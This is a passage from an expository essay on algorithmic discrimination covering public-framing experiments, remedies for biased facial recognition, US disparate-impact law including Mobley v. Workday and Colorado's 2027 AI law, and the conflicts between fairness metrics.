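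The evidence for this is weaker than its fame suggests. Ostfeld and Mutz (2014) point out in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News* that the clips came from real broadcasts, so they differed in many ways besides whether they featured an individual. The results also varied widely between issues, and some were not statistically significant. The evidence for the last step, from blame to opinions about policy, was mostly correlational.

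Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, tested on 197 American students whether framing changes beliefs about who is responsible for a problem, and whether those beliefs are tied to support for a policy. Some students read a statistical article in favour of abolishing Social Security, the public pension program. Others read the same arguments in a story about a retiree who wanted to abolish it, and a control group read an unrelated article about bees. The stories persuaded more readers than the statistics did. When the retiree was a 73-year-old chief executive, the story also made readers more likely to see retirement as each person's own responsibility, and readers who held this belief tended to support the program less. That link did not appear when he was a 65-year-old whose memory problems forced him to retire. The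 reason is unclear, because readers thought the two men equally typical of older people.

Research on charity seems to contradict Iyengar. People favour more aid when they read that "Jill" has a rare disease than when they read that dozens of women have it. Ostfeld and Mutz suspected that the effect depends on whether readers see themselves in the victim, and tested this by giving news stories about immigration to a representative sample of white Americans. Naming a victim increased support for policies that would help, but only if the victim was very similar to the reader. Stories about a named victim unlike the reader were less effective than stories about unidentified people.

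None of these experiments was about algorithms, but they suggest a difficulty for campaigners against algorithmic harm. The story of one man jailed because of a faulty match may move readers who can imagine being him, but move others less than a table of error rates would. Because the victims of biased systems often belong to minorities, many readers will be in the second group.

### Less outrage at an algorithm

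A frame can also affect how angry people are. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, ran eight studies on this. In most of them, participants read about a company that hired almost no women because the first screening gave women lower ratings. Half were told that a human recruiter had done the screening, and half that an algorithm had. Everything else in the story was the same. Participants then answered on scales from 0 to 100:

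| What participants rated | Algorithm | Human recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced motive | 59.4 | 74.7 |
| Outrage at the discrimination | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| Outrage at the company, in a separate study | 64.5 | 60.2 (no significant difference) |
| Company's liability for intentional discrimination, in a study of men only | 49.1 | 66.6 |

The first two rows come from 770 Americans, and the gap in outrage was a modest 0.42 standard deviations. Bigman and colleagues started with 240 participants, found no significant difference and then recruited more, which can produce a false positive. But five further experiments on sex, race and age discrimination also found less outrage at the algorithm, with gaps from 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest gap was in the largest sample, about 1,500 people in Britain.

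The difference in perceived motive statistically accounted for the difference in outrage. To test this more directly, the researchers told some participants about the algorithm's programmers. On a seven-point scale, outrage averaged 5.83 when the programmers worked for a company known for treating women badly, and 4.96 when they worked for one founded by women that paid both sexes equally. The algorithm did the same thing in both versions. But motive cannot be the whole explanation, because describing the algorithm as humanlike, with tastes and opinions of its own, made participants see more prejudice in it but did not make them angrier.

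Participants disliked the company's use of an algorithm even before they heard about any discrimination. Once they had heard, they were about as angry at the company that used an algorithm as at the one that didn't. When screening had increased the number of women hired, participants praised the company less if software had done the screening.

Only one of the studies came close to asking about remedies. The 155 participants, all employees of Norwegian technology companies, were again somewhat less outraged by the algorithm, particularly if they considered themselves knowledgeable about AI. The researchers also asked whether the company should apologise, hold an internal audit, try to hire more women, and get rid of the recruiter or the software. There was no significant difference on any of these questions. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect, but there was no sign that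 less anger meant less demand for action.

Later research has not settled the matter. Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022), in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*, found the opposite in four studies, whose 1,252 participants saw more sexism in an algorithm than in a person who had acted identically. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that when an AI system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, people blamed its developer and user more, but not the system itself. Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands, who held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as by staff, but less responsible if an outside company had built the algorithm. This gives an agency that fears blame a reason to buy its software rather than build it.

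Most of these participants were judging something that had happened to other people. *For Me or Against Me?* found that people who received an unfavourable decision themselves reacted less negatively if it came from AI, because they thought AI was fairer. The decisions in that research might or might not have been discriminatory. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi and Giannetti, 2026) studied women, older adults and racial minorities whose own group suffered discrimination. These participants reacted more negatively to the company when the cause was unrepresentative data or a proxy such as a postal code, because the algorithm seemed to sort people into social groups as a prejudiced person would. So even a technical explanation can make people angrier, depending on how it describes what the software did.

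Together, these results suggest that people may excuse the software without excusing the organisation that uses it. A company that blames its algorithm could therefore gain less than it hopes, unless it can also blame a supplier.

### How the public thinks about AI and inequity

The FrameWorks Institute, a US non-profit that studies how people understand social issues, interviewed AI researchers and advocates, and then members of the American public, about algorithms in policing, child welfare and health care. Many people thought of AI as any impressive new gadget, or as a mysterious fortune-teller. Others worried about robots replacing humans, which made them less likely to consider that software can amplify human bias. Some saw AI as a luxury that not everyone can afford, so any inequality seemed a normal part of consumer life. People were open to some government action, but they wanted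 to punish "bad actors" more than to regulate an industry.

That last habit does not fit well with the outrage experiments. If people look for a villain and the software does not seem capable of malice, they may conclude that nothing needs fixing. The Dutch survey offers some evidence against this, since its participants still held the public body responsible. Interviews can show how people reason but not how common each way of reasoning is.

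The choice of baseline also frames the issue. In a YouGov survey of 11,000 people in eight European countries, half were asked about discrimination by human recruiters before being asked about AI, and the other half were asked in the reverse order. According to the University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, people who first thought about human bias found AI less problematic, while those who started with AI became more critical of humans. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, warned that anyone who wants the public to accept an AI system could talk about human failings instead of showing that the system is fair. A fair comparison needs test results for both humans and AI, as Amsterdam had.

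Hopeful frames can also narrow the remedies people consider. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, Abeba Birhane argued that hunger and violence against women require political decisions, and that "AI for good" projects treat them as technical problems. Birhane wants governments to demand evidence of the promised benefits before they adopt AI systems. The Colorado child protection trial shows that governments can do this.

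These studies don't show whether framing changes laws. Most measured what people felt or believed within minutes of reading about an invented company, while legislators also respond to budgets, lobbyists, courts and events. The closest evidence is Rose and Baumgartner's *Framing the Poor*, which traced American coverage of poverty from 1960 to 2008. Early coverage discussed the structural causes of poverty, and later coverage increasingly portrayed poor people as cheats. Government policy became less generous as the coverage changed. Iyengar's theory predicts this, but politicians may have changed both the coverage and the policy.

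### Four diagnoses and their remedies

In *Bringing Power In*, Shobita Parthasarathy and Jared Katzman sort proposals for fairer AI into four kinds. Technical solutions improve the data and the software. Organisational ones change who works at a company and how, for example through ethics teams and training. Legal solutions include bans, audits and duties to disclose. Civic ones give the public more influence over what gets built. They think all four will prevent some harm but achieve too little as long as a few companies hold most of the power.

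The kinds of solution correspond roughly to different diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Typical remedy | Who is responsible | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical error** | Better data, a different target, more testing | The developer | An accurate system can still serve an unjust purpose. |
| **Careless organisation** | Training, human review, a way to appeal | The deployer | Staff may see a problem but have no authority to fix it. |
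| **Unjust structure** | New laws, public spending, a say for the people affected | Legislators, funders and citizens | Change takes years, and individual culprits can escape notice. |
| **Purposeful exploitation** | Penalties, compensation, a ban on the practice | Whoever profits, and the authorities able to stop them | Harm that nobody chose goes unaddressed. |

The last two rows overlap in practice, because McKeown's avoidable injustices call for both reform and blame. People who agree on a diagnosis can also disagree about the remedy. Johnson describes a proposal by Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang for "algorithmic reparation". They think ignoring gender in a hiring program only preserves the advantage men already have, so the program should deliberately raise the scores of women and other disadvantaged applicants. This is a technical remedy for a structural injustice, and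 Johnson replies that it does not go far enough, because the technology industry would still distribute power and opportunity as it does now.

Organisational remedies depend on whether the organisation listens, and a company can accept that carelessness is the problem, hire people to correct it and then ignore them. Parthasarathy and Katzman give the example of Google's ethical AI group, whose leaders, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs after refusing to withdraw a paper on the harms of large language models. Companies also tend to cut their ethics teams first when money is short.

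Civic remedies can change which problem gets attention. Residents of Pittsburgh had long complained about pollution from a nearby factory, but did not have enough data to interest the authorities. Computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University came to their meetings and built a system that combined air measurements, pictures of smoke and residents' reports of bad smells. Federal officials agreed to review the factory's compliance, and later that year its owner announced that it would close. The data may not have caused the closure. But a company looking for bias in its products would not have thought of this project, because the residents' problem had nothing to do with those products.

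### Facial recognition

Facial recognition is an example of a problem with several competing diagnoses. Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study, *Gender Shades*, tested three programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

Many companies treated this as a defect in their data. They collected more pictures of women and people with dark skin, and retrained their programs. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the three programs' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's program, which the first test had not covered, misclassified 31.4% of them. The contrast suggests that public embarrassment contributed to the improvement. The second test used the same photographs as the first, so it may overstate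 how well the programs handled other faces.

The search for photographs also caused harm. Parthasarathy and Katzman report that a Google contractor in Atlanta paid homeless Black men a few dollars each to play with a phone, which took pictures of their faces without their informed consent. In trying to meet the demand for fairer data, the contractor exploited people whom the fairer product was supposed to help.

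Police use a different kind of program, which compares a face with photographs of known people. *Gender Shades* tested how well programs guess a person's sex, so it did not measure how often the police would identify the wrong person. By August 2023, Detroit police had wrongly arrested three Black people after a false match. Better software would make false matches rarer, but the officers had also relied too heavily on the result. In a 2024 legal settlement, the city agreed that police would no longer arrest anyone because of a match alone. That rule treats the problem as one of careless organisation. Training would be another remedy of the same kind, but according to Parthasarathy and Katzman, only 5% of the officials for whom the FBI's facial recognition course was meant had taken it.

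Other critics saw the problem as surveillance. San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using facial recognition in 2019, and Boston did so in 2020. Parthasarathy and Katzman complain that cities often justified their bans by the technology's poor accuracy with minorities. That justification weakens as the software improves. Some cities have used facial recognition cameras to watch residents of public housing, many of them Black, and greater accuracy would make this surveillance more effective. New York State avoided this weakness when it banned the technology from schools. Before the ban, a state office examined the software's accuracy but concluded that even an accurate version would violate students' rights.

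The city bans have had mixed results. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin got around their cities' bans by having neighbouring police forces run facial recognition searches for them. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020 but let police use it again for violent crimes in 2022. Virginia replaced a near-ban on local police use with a set of rules within about a year. Because some bans have been loosened and others evaded, the number of cities with a ban is a poor guide to how often police use facial recognition.

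Each remedy did part of what its supporters wanted. The retrained programs made fewer errors, and the bans made searches harder for some police forces. But if a city had only demanded better accuracy, it would not have addressed the objections of residents who did not want cameras outside their homes. Banning only police use would not have helped a Black customer whose phone did not recognise her.

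### Do small repairs prevent larger ones?

Some critics think technical repairs are harmful as well as inadequate, because once a company has fixed the visible fault, the public loses interest and politicians can treat the matter as closed. Narayanan raises a related doubt about whether fairness is a good way to describe these problems.

The history of facial recognition does not fit this claim well. Before most of the city bans, IBM and Microsoft had both reduced the errors that *Gender Shades* found, yet in June 2020 both announced that they would stop selling the technology to American police, at least temporarily. But these announcements came during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, and nobody knows whether the bans would have come sooner or gone further if the software had not improved.

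Amsterdam's Smart Check project provides evidence for both sides. Reweighting the data helped the project continue after the Participation Council had asked the city to stop it. But the city was also measuring bias, which gave it a reason to end the project when the reduction in bias did not last.

Leaving a fault unfixed does not necessarily create pressure for deeper reform either. Parthasarathy and Katzman mention the pulse oximeter, a device that measures blood oxygen through the skin. Scientists had known for years that it was less accurate on dark skin, which can lead doctors to withhold oxygen from patients who need it. Health ministries took notice only after 2020, and until then patients had neither a better device nor wider reform.

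These are single cases, and a proper test would compare similar people or places with and without a small repair. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran such experiments on climate policy in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). They offered some participants a mild measure that would sign households up for green energy unless they opted out. These participants were less willing to support a carbon tax, apparently because they hoped to solve the problem cheaply. The effect disappeared when the researchers told them how little the mild measure would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. If people think about algorithms in the same way, a company that announces a repair should also have to say which complaints it does not address.

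## Does the law look for intent or for effect?

A company that repairs its software voluntarily can choose which complaints to take seriously, but a lawsuit can force it to answer the others if the law recognises the harm. American discrimination law has two tests for recognising harm. The intent test covers disparate treatment, meaning unequal treatment because of a protected trait, and the effect test covers disparate impact, meaning unequal results from a practice that looks neutral. Only the effect test covers harm that nobody planned, and Barocas and Selbst thought discrimination by hiring software was nearly always unplanned. Since 2025 the federal government has been trying to narrow the effect test.

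### Two rulings about written tests

The effect test comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, required workers to have a high-school education or pass a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with doing the job well, and both excluded more Black people than white people. The lower courts had found that the company did not mean to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against it anyway, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Court wrote that Congress had aimed the law at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". The quotation appears in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that would greatly narrow the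 ruling.

Five years later, in *Washington v. Davis*, Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. challenged a written test that they failed more often than white applicants did. They relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and lost, because a neutral rule does not violate that guarantee simply by burdening more people of one race. They needed to show that there was a discriminatory purpose behind the test.

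The rulings are consistent because they interpret different texts. Title VII is a statute that covers public and private employers, while the Constitution restrains only governments, but in everything they do. A defendant jailed because of a biased risk score cannot use Title VII, which covers employment, and would have to prove purpose to win a constitutional claim of race discrimination. Police forces, hospitals and welfare offices that take federal money also come under Title VI of the same act. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its Title VI rules, arguing that the statute forbids only intentional discrimination. Federal law therefore does little to address the effects of many of the systems that worry researchers most. The effect test has been strongest in employment.

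### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted joint guidelines on hiring tests. Under a rule of thumb in the guidelines, officials divide each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. They generally regard a result below four-fifths as evidence of a disparate impact.

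Suppose 200 white people and 100 Black people apply to a delivery company. Its software passes 120 of the white applicants and 40 of the Black applicants on to a recruiter. The selection rates are 60% and 40%. Dividing 40 by 60 gives 0.67, so the company falls short of the 0.8 threshold. If the software had passed 48 Black applicants, the ratio would have been 0.8.

The ratio can mislead in both directions. If five people from each group apply and the software passes three white applicants and two Black ones, the ratio is again 0.67, but a single person accounts for the whole gap. If a lenient screen passes 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.92, although Black applicants fail five times as often. The guidelines therefore also allow officials to consider sample size and statistical significance. In the pymetrics records, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.90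 across all positions, but about one position in nine still had a gap large enough to invite scrutiny. Whether a tool passes can thus depend on whether someone totals the results by vendor, employer or job.

Falling below four-fifths does not break the law by itself. A case that gets as far as a trial has three steps, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991:

1. The applicants prove that a particular practice, here the screening software, caused the gap.
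2. The employer then has to prove that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused an equally effective alternative with a smaller gap.

The first step stops applicants from relying on raw statistics about a workforce. In 1989 the Supreme Court considered an Alaskan salmon cannery where most of the cannery workers were non-white and most of the other staff were white. The Court ruled that this contrast was not enough, since many innocent causes could explain it. The workers had to identify the practice responsible. The Court also required them to persuade it that the employer's justification was inadequate. Congress reversed this last requirement in 1991 but left the rest in place.

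For the second step, the 1978 guidelines call for a validation study, which provides evidence that a test predicts or measures what the job requires. If Narayanan is right that employers buy hiring software without such evidence, those employers would have trouble defending a large gap.

### The federal government's case against the effect test

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The order objects to what it calls "a near insurmountable presumption" that unequal outcomes are unlawful. The EEOC later decided to stop investigating complaints based on effects alone. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on legal questions,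 whether the agency's interpretation of Title VII was constitutional. The office replied on June 9, 2026 that the interpretation was unconstitutional.

The opinion mainly argues that because nearly every job requirement disadvantages some protected group, an employer who could be liable for any gap has a reason to watch the racial balance of its workforce and adjust it. Adjusting it means making decisions because of race. The government may not discriminate by race itself, so in the office's view it may not pressure private employers into doing so either.

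The office's best example is New Haven, Connecticut, where white firefighters did better than others on a promotion exam. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose such a lawsuit. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court would eventually have to decide whether the effect test was compatible with equal protection. The Court has not decided this for Title VII, but in 2026 it ruled in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting rights case, that a similar effect-based provision applies only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

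The Office of Legal Counsel wants to read Title VII the same way. It says unequal results matter because they can expose an employer's hidden motive. It argues that even *Griggs* fits this reading, because Duke Power had rigidly segregated jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

The opinion derives three changes from this, one for each step of a lawsuit. When they sue, applicants must give facts linking the gap to a specific practice, and they must later prove the link. Employers need only show that the practice is a reasonable way to pursue a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high-school graduation requirements count as job-related unless an applicant shows otherwise. Any alternative that applicants propose must work just as well and cost no more, and the employer wins if either point is reasonably debatable.

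The incentive that worries the office is real, and software strengthens it. A manager can't easily adjust the instincts of forty recruiters, but a vendor can change a model until the selection rates match. The opinion treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. A vendor that drops employment gaps from its model because they exclude too many Black applicants might therefore be discriminating against white applicants. But the opinion also treats an employer's refusal to adopt an equally good alternative with a smaller racial disparity as a sign of hidden prejudice. An employer presented with such an alternative may have no safe response, since either adopting or refusing it could count as evidence of intent.

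### The civil rights reply

Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, had already objected when the agency adopted its plan to stop investigating these complaints. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that she cited the growing use of AI tools in employment decisions and the "inherent biases" they can contain. If the effect test serves only to uncover hidden motives, it doesn't cover a model that has learned a discriminatory pattern without anyone's knowledge.

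Defenders of *Griggs* can also appeal to the text. In 1991, Congress wrote "business necessity" into the statute and required employers to prove it. The Office of Legal Counsel reads "necessity" to include whatever is convenient or helpful, citing cases in which the Supreme Court read the word that loosely. That reading is possible, but it leaves employers with very little to prove, even though Congress had just overturned a ruling because it required too little of them.

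Employers also don't always need racial balancing to avoid liability. Duke Power could have dropped its diploma requirement without counting anyone by race, and white applicants who had left school early would have benefited too. The opinion's argument would be more persuasive if it estimated how often employers respond to the effect test with quotas and how often they drop a bad requirement.

Even on the narrow reading, the law forbids arbitrary barriers with no plausible relation to the job, so some faulty software might be unlawful. Retorio's product seems a good example, since it scored the same video much higher when a bookshelf stood behind the applicant. But a vendor could reply that the score as a whole measures something useful, and the opinion's presumption would support that reply.

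The opinion's direct legal force is limited. It guides federal agencies, but the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that it neither amends Title VII nor binds courts. Private lawsuits and state-law claims survive, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The opinion also doesn't cover age discrimination, because courts applying the Constitution review age distinctions less strictly than racial ones. But employers will probably repeat the opinion's arguments in court, and a court may accept them. People who complain about effects have lost an investigator with the power to demand records and now have to find a lawyer instead.

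### Who is responsible when a vendor screens for an employer?

The most important American lawsuit about hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its tools and got none. The news outlet Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports that some rejections arrived within hours, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that no person had looked at the application. They also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, could have revealed his race to the software.

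Workday replied that it does not hire anybody and is not an employer, an employment agency or an employer's agent, the three groups that the federal laws cover. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes a hypothetical question that Judge Rita Lin put to both sides before a hearing in May 2024. She asked whether anybody would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a service that screened out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers might not know what the service did, and the vendor would say that it had rejected no one.

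In July 2024, Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as an agent. Lin found that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers handed Workday their traditional task of rejecting candidates or advancing them to an interview. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* explains Lin's reasoning that companies could otherwise escape responsibility for hiring by delegating it. Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the claims about effects continue, so most of the case would have ended without the effect test.

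Several later rulings also went mostly against Workday:

- **May 2025.** Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join a nationwide age claim. The threshold at this stage is low, and its main purpose was to let people know that they could join.
- **March 2026.** Lin ruled that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring effect-based age claims. HR Dive (2026) notes that two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held the opposite.
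- **June 2026.** Two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, Lin allowed claims under California law, even for applicants and jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

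These rulings concern which claims may go forward. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates, and the company denies that it does. A trial judge's view that a vendor can be an agent does not bind other judges, but it gives them a detailed example to follow.

The parties now dispute whether the plaintiffs can sue as a group. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each employer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features and how to set them up, and that for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence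 that its AI scored them.

Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is limited evidence, because those outcomes are normal with or without AI. The plaintiffs say that employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made about 27 million job offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. To find out whether the software made a difference, one would have to compare how often older and younger applicants succeeded at each kind of employer.

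Nobody has done this for age. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the parties exchanged does not contain it. An applicant cannot work out a four-fifths ratio without knowing whom the software scored and which group each person belonged to, and applicants usually cannot get either fact. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. If the plaintiffs lose, each could still sue separately, but few people can pay for a statistical study over one rejected application.

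### Colorado replaces a duty of care

State legislatures can write their own rules, and in 2024 Colorado passed one of the most ambitious. Its law required organisations that use high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Compliance therefore depended on the precautions an organisation took, rather than on intent or effect alone. An employer could break the law without meaning any harm if it never checked its software, but could comply even if the software produced a gap, provided it had looked for the problem and acted sensibly on what it found. In McKeown's terms, the law targeted avoidable injustice.

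The AI company xAI challenged the law in court, where the case led to an order in April 2026. The following month, before the start date the law then had, at the end of June, the legislature passed a replacement. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It drops the duty of reasonable care and instead gives individuals a set of rights when software materially influences a decision about a job, a home, a loan, schooling or public benefits:

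| Right | What the organisation must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Tell people in advance that it uses such software. | A prominent public notice is enough. |
| **Explanation** | Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, describe it and the software's part in it. On request, name the product, its developer and the kinds of data used. | The organisation may withhold trade secrets if it says that it is doing so. |
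| **Correction** | Tell people how to correct false personal data. | Opinions, predictions and scores do not count. |
| **Human review** | Let a trained person with the power to overrule the decision look at the evidence again, without defaulting to the software's answer. | Only "to the extent commercially reasonable". |

A woman's application might score badly because she spent a year in cancer treatment. The right of correction doesn't help her, because the record of the gap in her work history is accurate. Human review might, if the reviewer understands why she was away. But it doesn't help people with similar gaps who never ask for a review, and a reviewer who sees one file at a time can't tell that the software marks down sick people in general. An employer that receives thousands of applications for each opening may also argue that reviewing them again is not commercially reasonable.

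The remedies differ because the two laws treat discrimination as different kinds of problem. The 2024 law treated it as a pattern that an organisation should look for among everyone it assesses. The new law treats it as a possible mistake in a single decision, which the person affected has to find and challenge. It does not require companies to compare results across groups.

The law also has wide exceptions. Most of the new duties do not apply to hospitals and other bodies covered by federal health privacy law, except in employment and some decisions about financial aid. They probably would not have applied to the biased program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The law also exempts technology for preventing fraud, which might include a system like Amsterdam's Smart Check.

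Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new rights. An organisation that breaks the rules usually gets 60 days to fix the problem before the attorney general can act, unless it broke them knowingly or repeatedly. This grace period expires in 2030. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs four-tenths of one employee. The attorney general must issue detailed rules by January 1, 2027, the same day the duties begin. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology firms, banks and other businesses have asked for changes to the draft, partly because they would have little time to comply.

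The new law is more useful to people who sue under older ones. It leaves Colorado's existing discrimination law intact, and following the new rules is no defence against a discrimination claim. If a court finds unlawful discrimination, it must divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer according to their fault. Neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its own discrimination, unless the deployer used the product in a way the developer never intended. These rules answer the question in *Mobley* more directly than agency theory does. The explanations would also show whether Workday's software had any part in the decision, a fact that Workday says is missing for most people in the age group. They would not show how other applicants fared.

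### Three causes and three legal theories

Edwin Eboigbe of the University of Illinois argues in a paper that AI bias has at least three causes, each with its own legal theory (presented in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination*, 2026). People often discuss AI bias as if it were one problem with one legal answer.

A programmer may deliberately write a discriminatory rule into the code. That is disparate treatment, which the intent test covers. The Dutch tax authority's use of citizenship as a sign of risk would be an example, although Dutch law governed that case. A system may also pick up a discriminatory pattern from old records without anyone having written such a rule, as Smart Check's first model apparently did. American law would treat this as disparate impact. Finally, developers may choose an input or a target without testing how it affects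 different groups. For such cases, Eboigbe suggests a duty to investigate, which courts have hardly developed.

The categories overlap. The hospital software's developer chose to predict spending without testing that choice, and the program then learned from records of unequal care. Sorting the causes is still worthwhile because, as Eboigbe notes, a defence against one legal theory can be useless or even damaging against another. "We never looked at race" is a good answer to an accusation of disparate treatment, but it is irrelevant to disparate impact, which depends on results. Under a duty to investigate, it amounts to admitting a breach.

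Colorado's 2024 law came close to creating such a duty, but the state has now abandoned it. New York City's audit law and the EU's AI Act require some checks in advance, but no general American statute does. This leaves the effect test to cover untested design choices, just as the federal government is pulling back from enforcing that test.

Ralph Richard Banks, Guy-Uriel Charles and two other law professors go further, arguing that AI may reinforce inequality between groups in ways that current doctrine is badly equipped to handle, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Banks et al. on Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (2026). Shared hiring software is a plausible example. If 50 employers buy the same product and each has a gap just small enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule, a court that examines them one at a time may find nothing wrong. But an applicant whom all 50 reject is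 harmed much more than any one of those cases would show. *Mobley* matters partly because it would let a court examine the vendor the employers share.

### One hiring tool under seven tests

The delivery company from the four-fifths example can show how much depends on the choice of test. Suppose it operates in Colorado and uses software to predict which applicants will stay for at least a year. The software was trained on the records of past employees and gives lower scores to applicants with gaps in their work history. The company has never compared the software's results by race. The vendor's figures show that high scorers stay somewhat longer, and a version that ignores gaps predicts almost as well.

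| Test | What decides the case | Probable result for the company |
|---|---|---|
| **Constitution** (*Washington v. Davis*) | Whether a government body chose the software for a racial purpose | The test does not apply to a private company. A city with the same software would probably win. |
| **Title VII, intent** | Whether the company treated applicants differently because of race | It wins, unless someone finds a rule about race or evidence of a hidden motive. |
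| **Four-fifths rule** | Whether the ratio of selection rates is at least 0.8 | It falls short, at 0.67. This is evidence of a disparate impact, but not yet a violation. |
| **Title VII, effect, under the 1978 guidelines** | Whether the company can prove that it needs the software | It could well lose, because the vendor's figures may not amount to a proper validation study. |
| **Title VII, effect, under the June 2026 opinion** | Whether the software is a reasonable way to pursue a valid purpose | It probably wins. Keeping staff is a valid purpose, and the alternative is slightly less accurate. |
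| **Colorado's 2024 law** | Whether the company took reasonable care to prevent discrimination | It would probably have lost, because it never checked. |
| **Colorado's law from 2027** | Whether it gave notice, an explanation and a chance of correction and review | It complies if it did these things, whatever the gap. Applicants can still sue under the state's discrimination law. |

The software and its results are the same in every row, but the rows differ in whether the company benefits from knowing the results. Under the 2024 Colorado law, a test for racial gaps would have been the company's best protection. Under the Justice Department's reading of Title VII, a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to test, because either response to a gap could be used against it. If it changes the software to help Black applicants, a rejected white applicant could cite the change as intentional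 discrimination. If it does nothing, its own test shows that it knew about the gap.

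## What can enforced fairness norms achieve?

The delivery company could avoid learning about its racial gap only because nobody required it to check. A fairness norm can take that choice away. It is a rule that a system must satisfy to stay in use, such as a limit on group disparities or a duty to audit. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide which disparity to measure, and a system that does well on one measure will often do badly on another.

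### Three measures that conflict

A fairness metric is a statistic that compares a system's results or errors across groups. Suppose a program flags defendants who are likely to miss a court date. It assesses 1,000 people from group A, 500 of whom would miss court, and 1,000 from group B, 200 of whom would. Three metrics are especially common:

- **Equal selection rates.** The program flags the same share of each group. The four-fifths rule is a loose version of this.
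- **Equal error rates.** Of the people who would come to court, the program wrongly flags the same share in each group. Of those who would miss it, the program overlooks the same share.
- **Equal predictive value.** A flag means the same thing for everyone, because the same share of flagged people in each group would miss court.

One program might perform like this:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
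| Would miss court | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Selection rate | 40% | 16% |
| Share of true cases flagged | 60% | 60% |
| Predictive value of a flag | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate (reliable people flagged) | 20% | 5% |

Three out of four flags are correct in both groups, so the program has equal predictive value. It also finds the same share of true cases in each group. But a reliable member of group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a reliable member of group B.

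The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that better programming cannot simply remove this conflict, because the numbers are tied together by arithmetic:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

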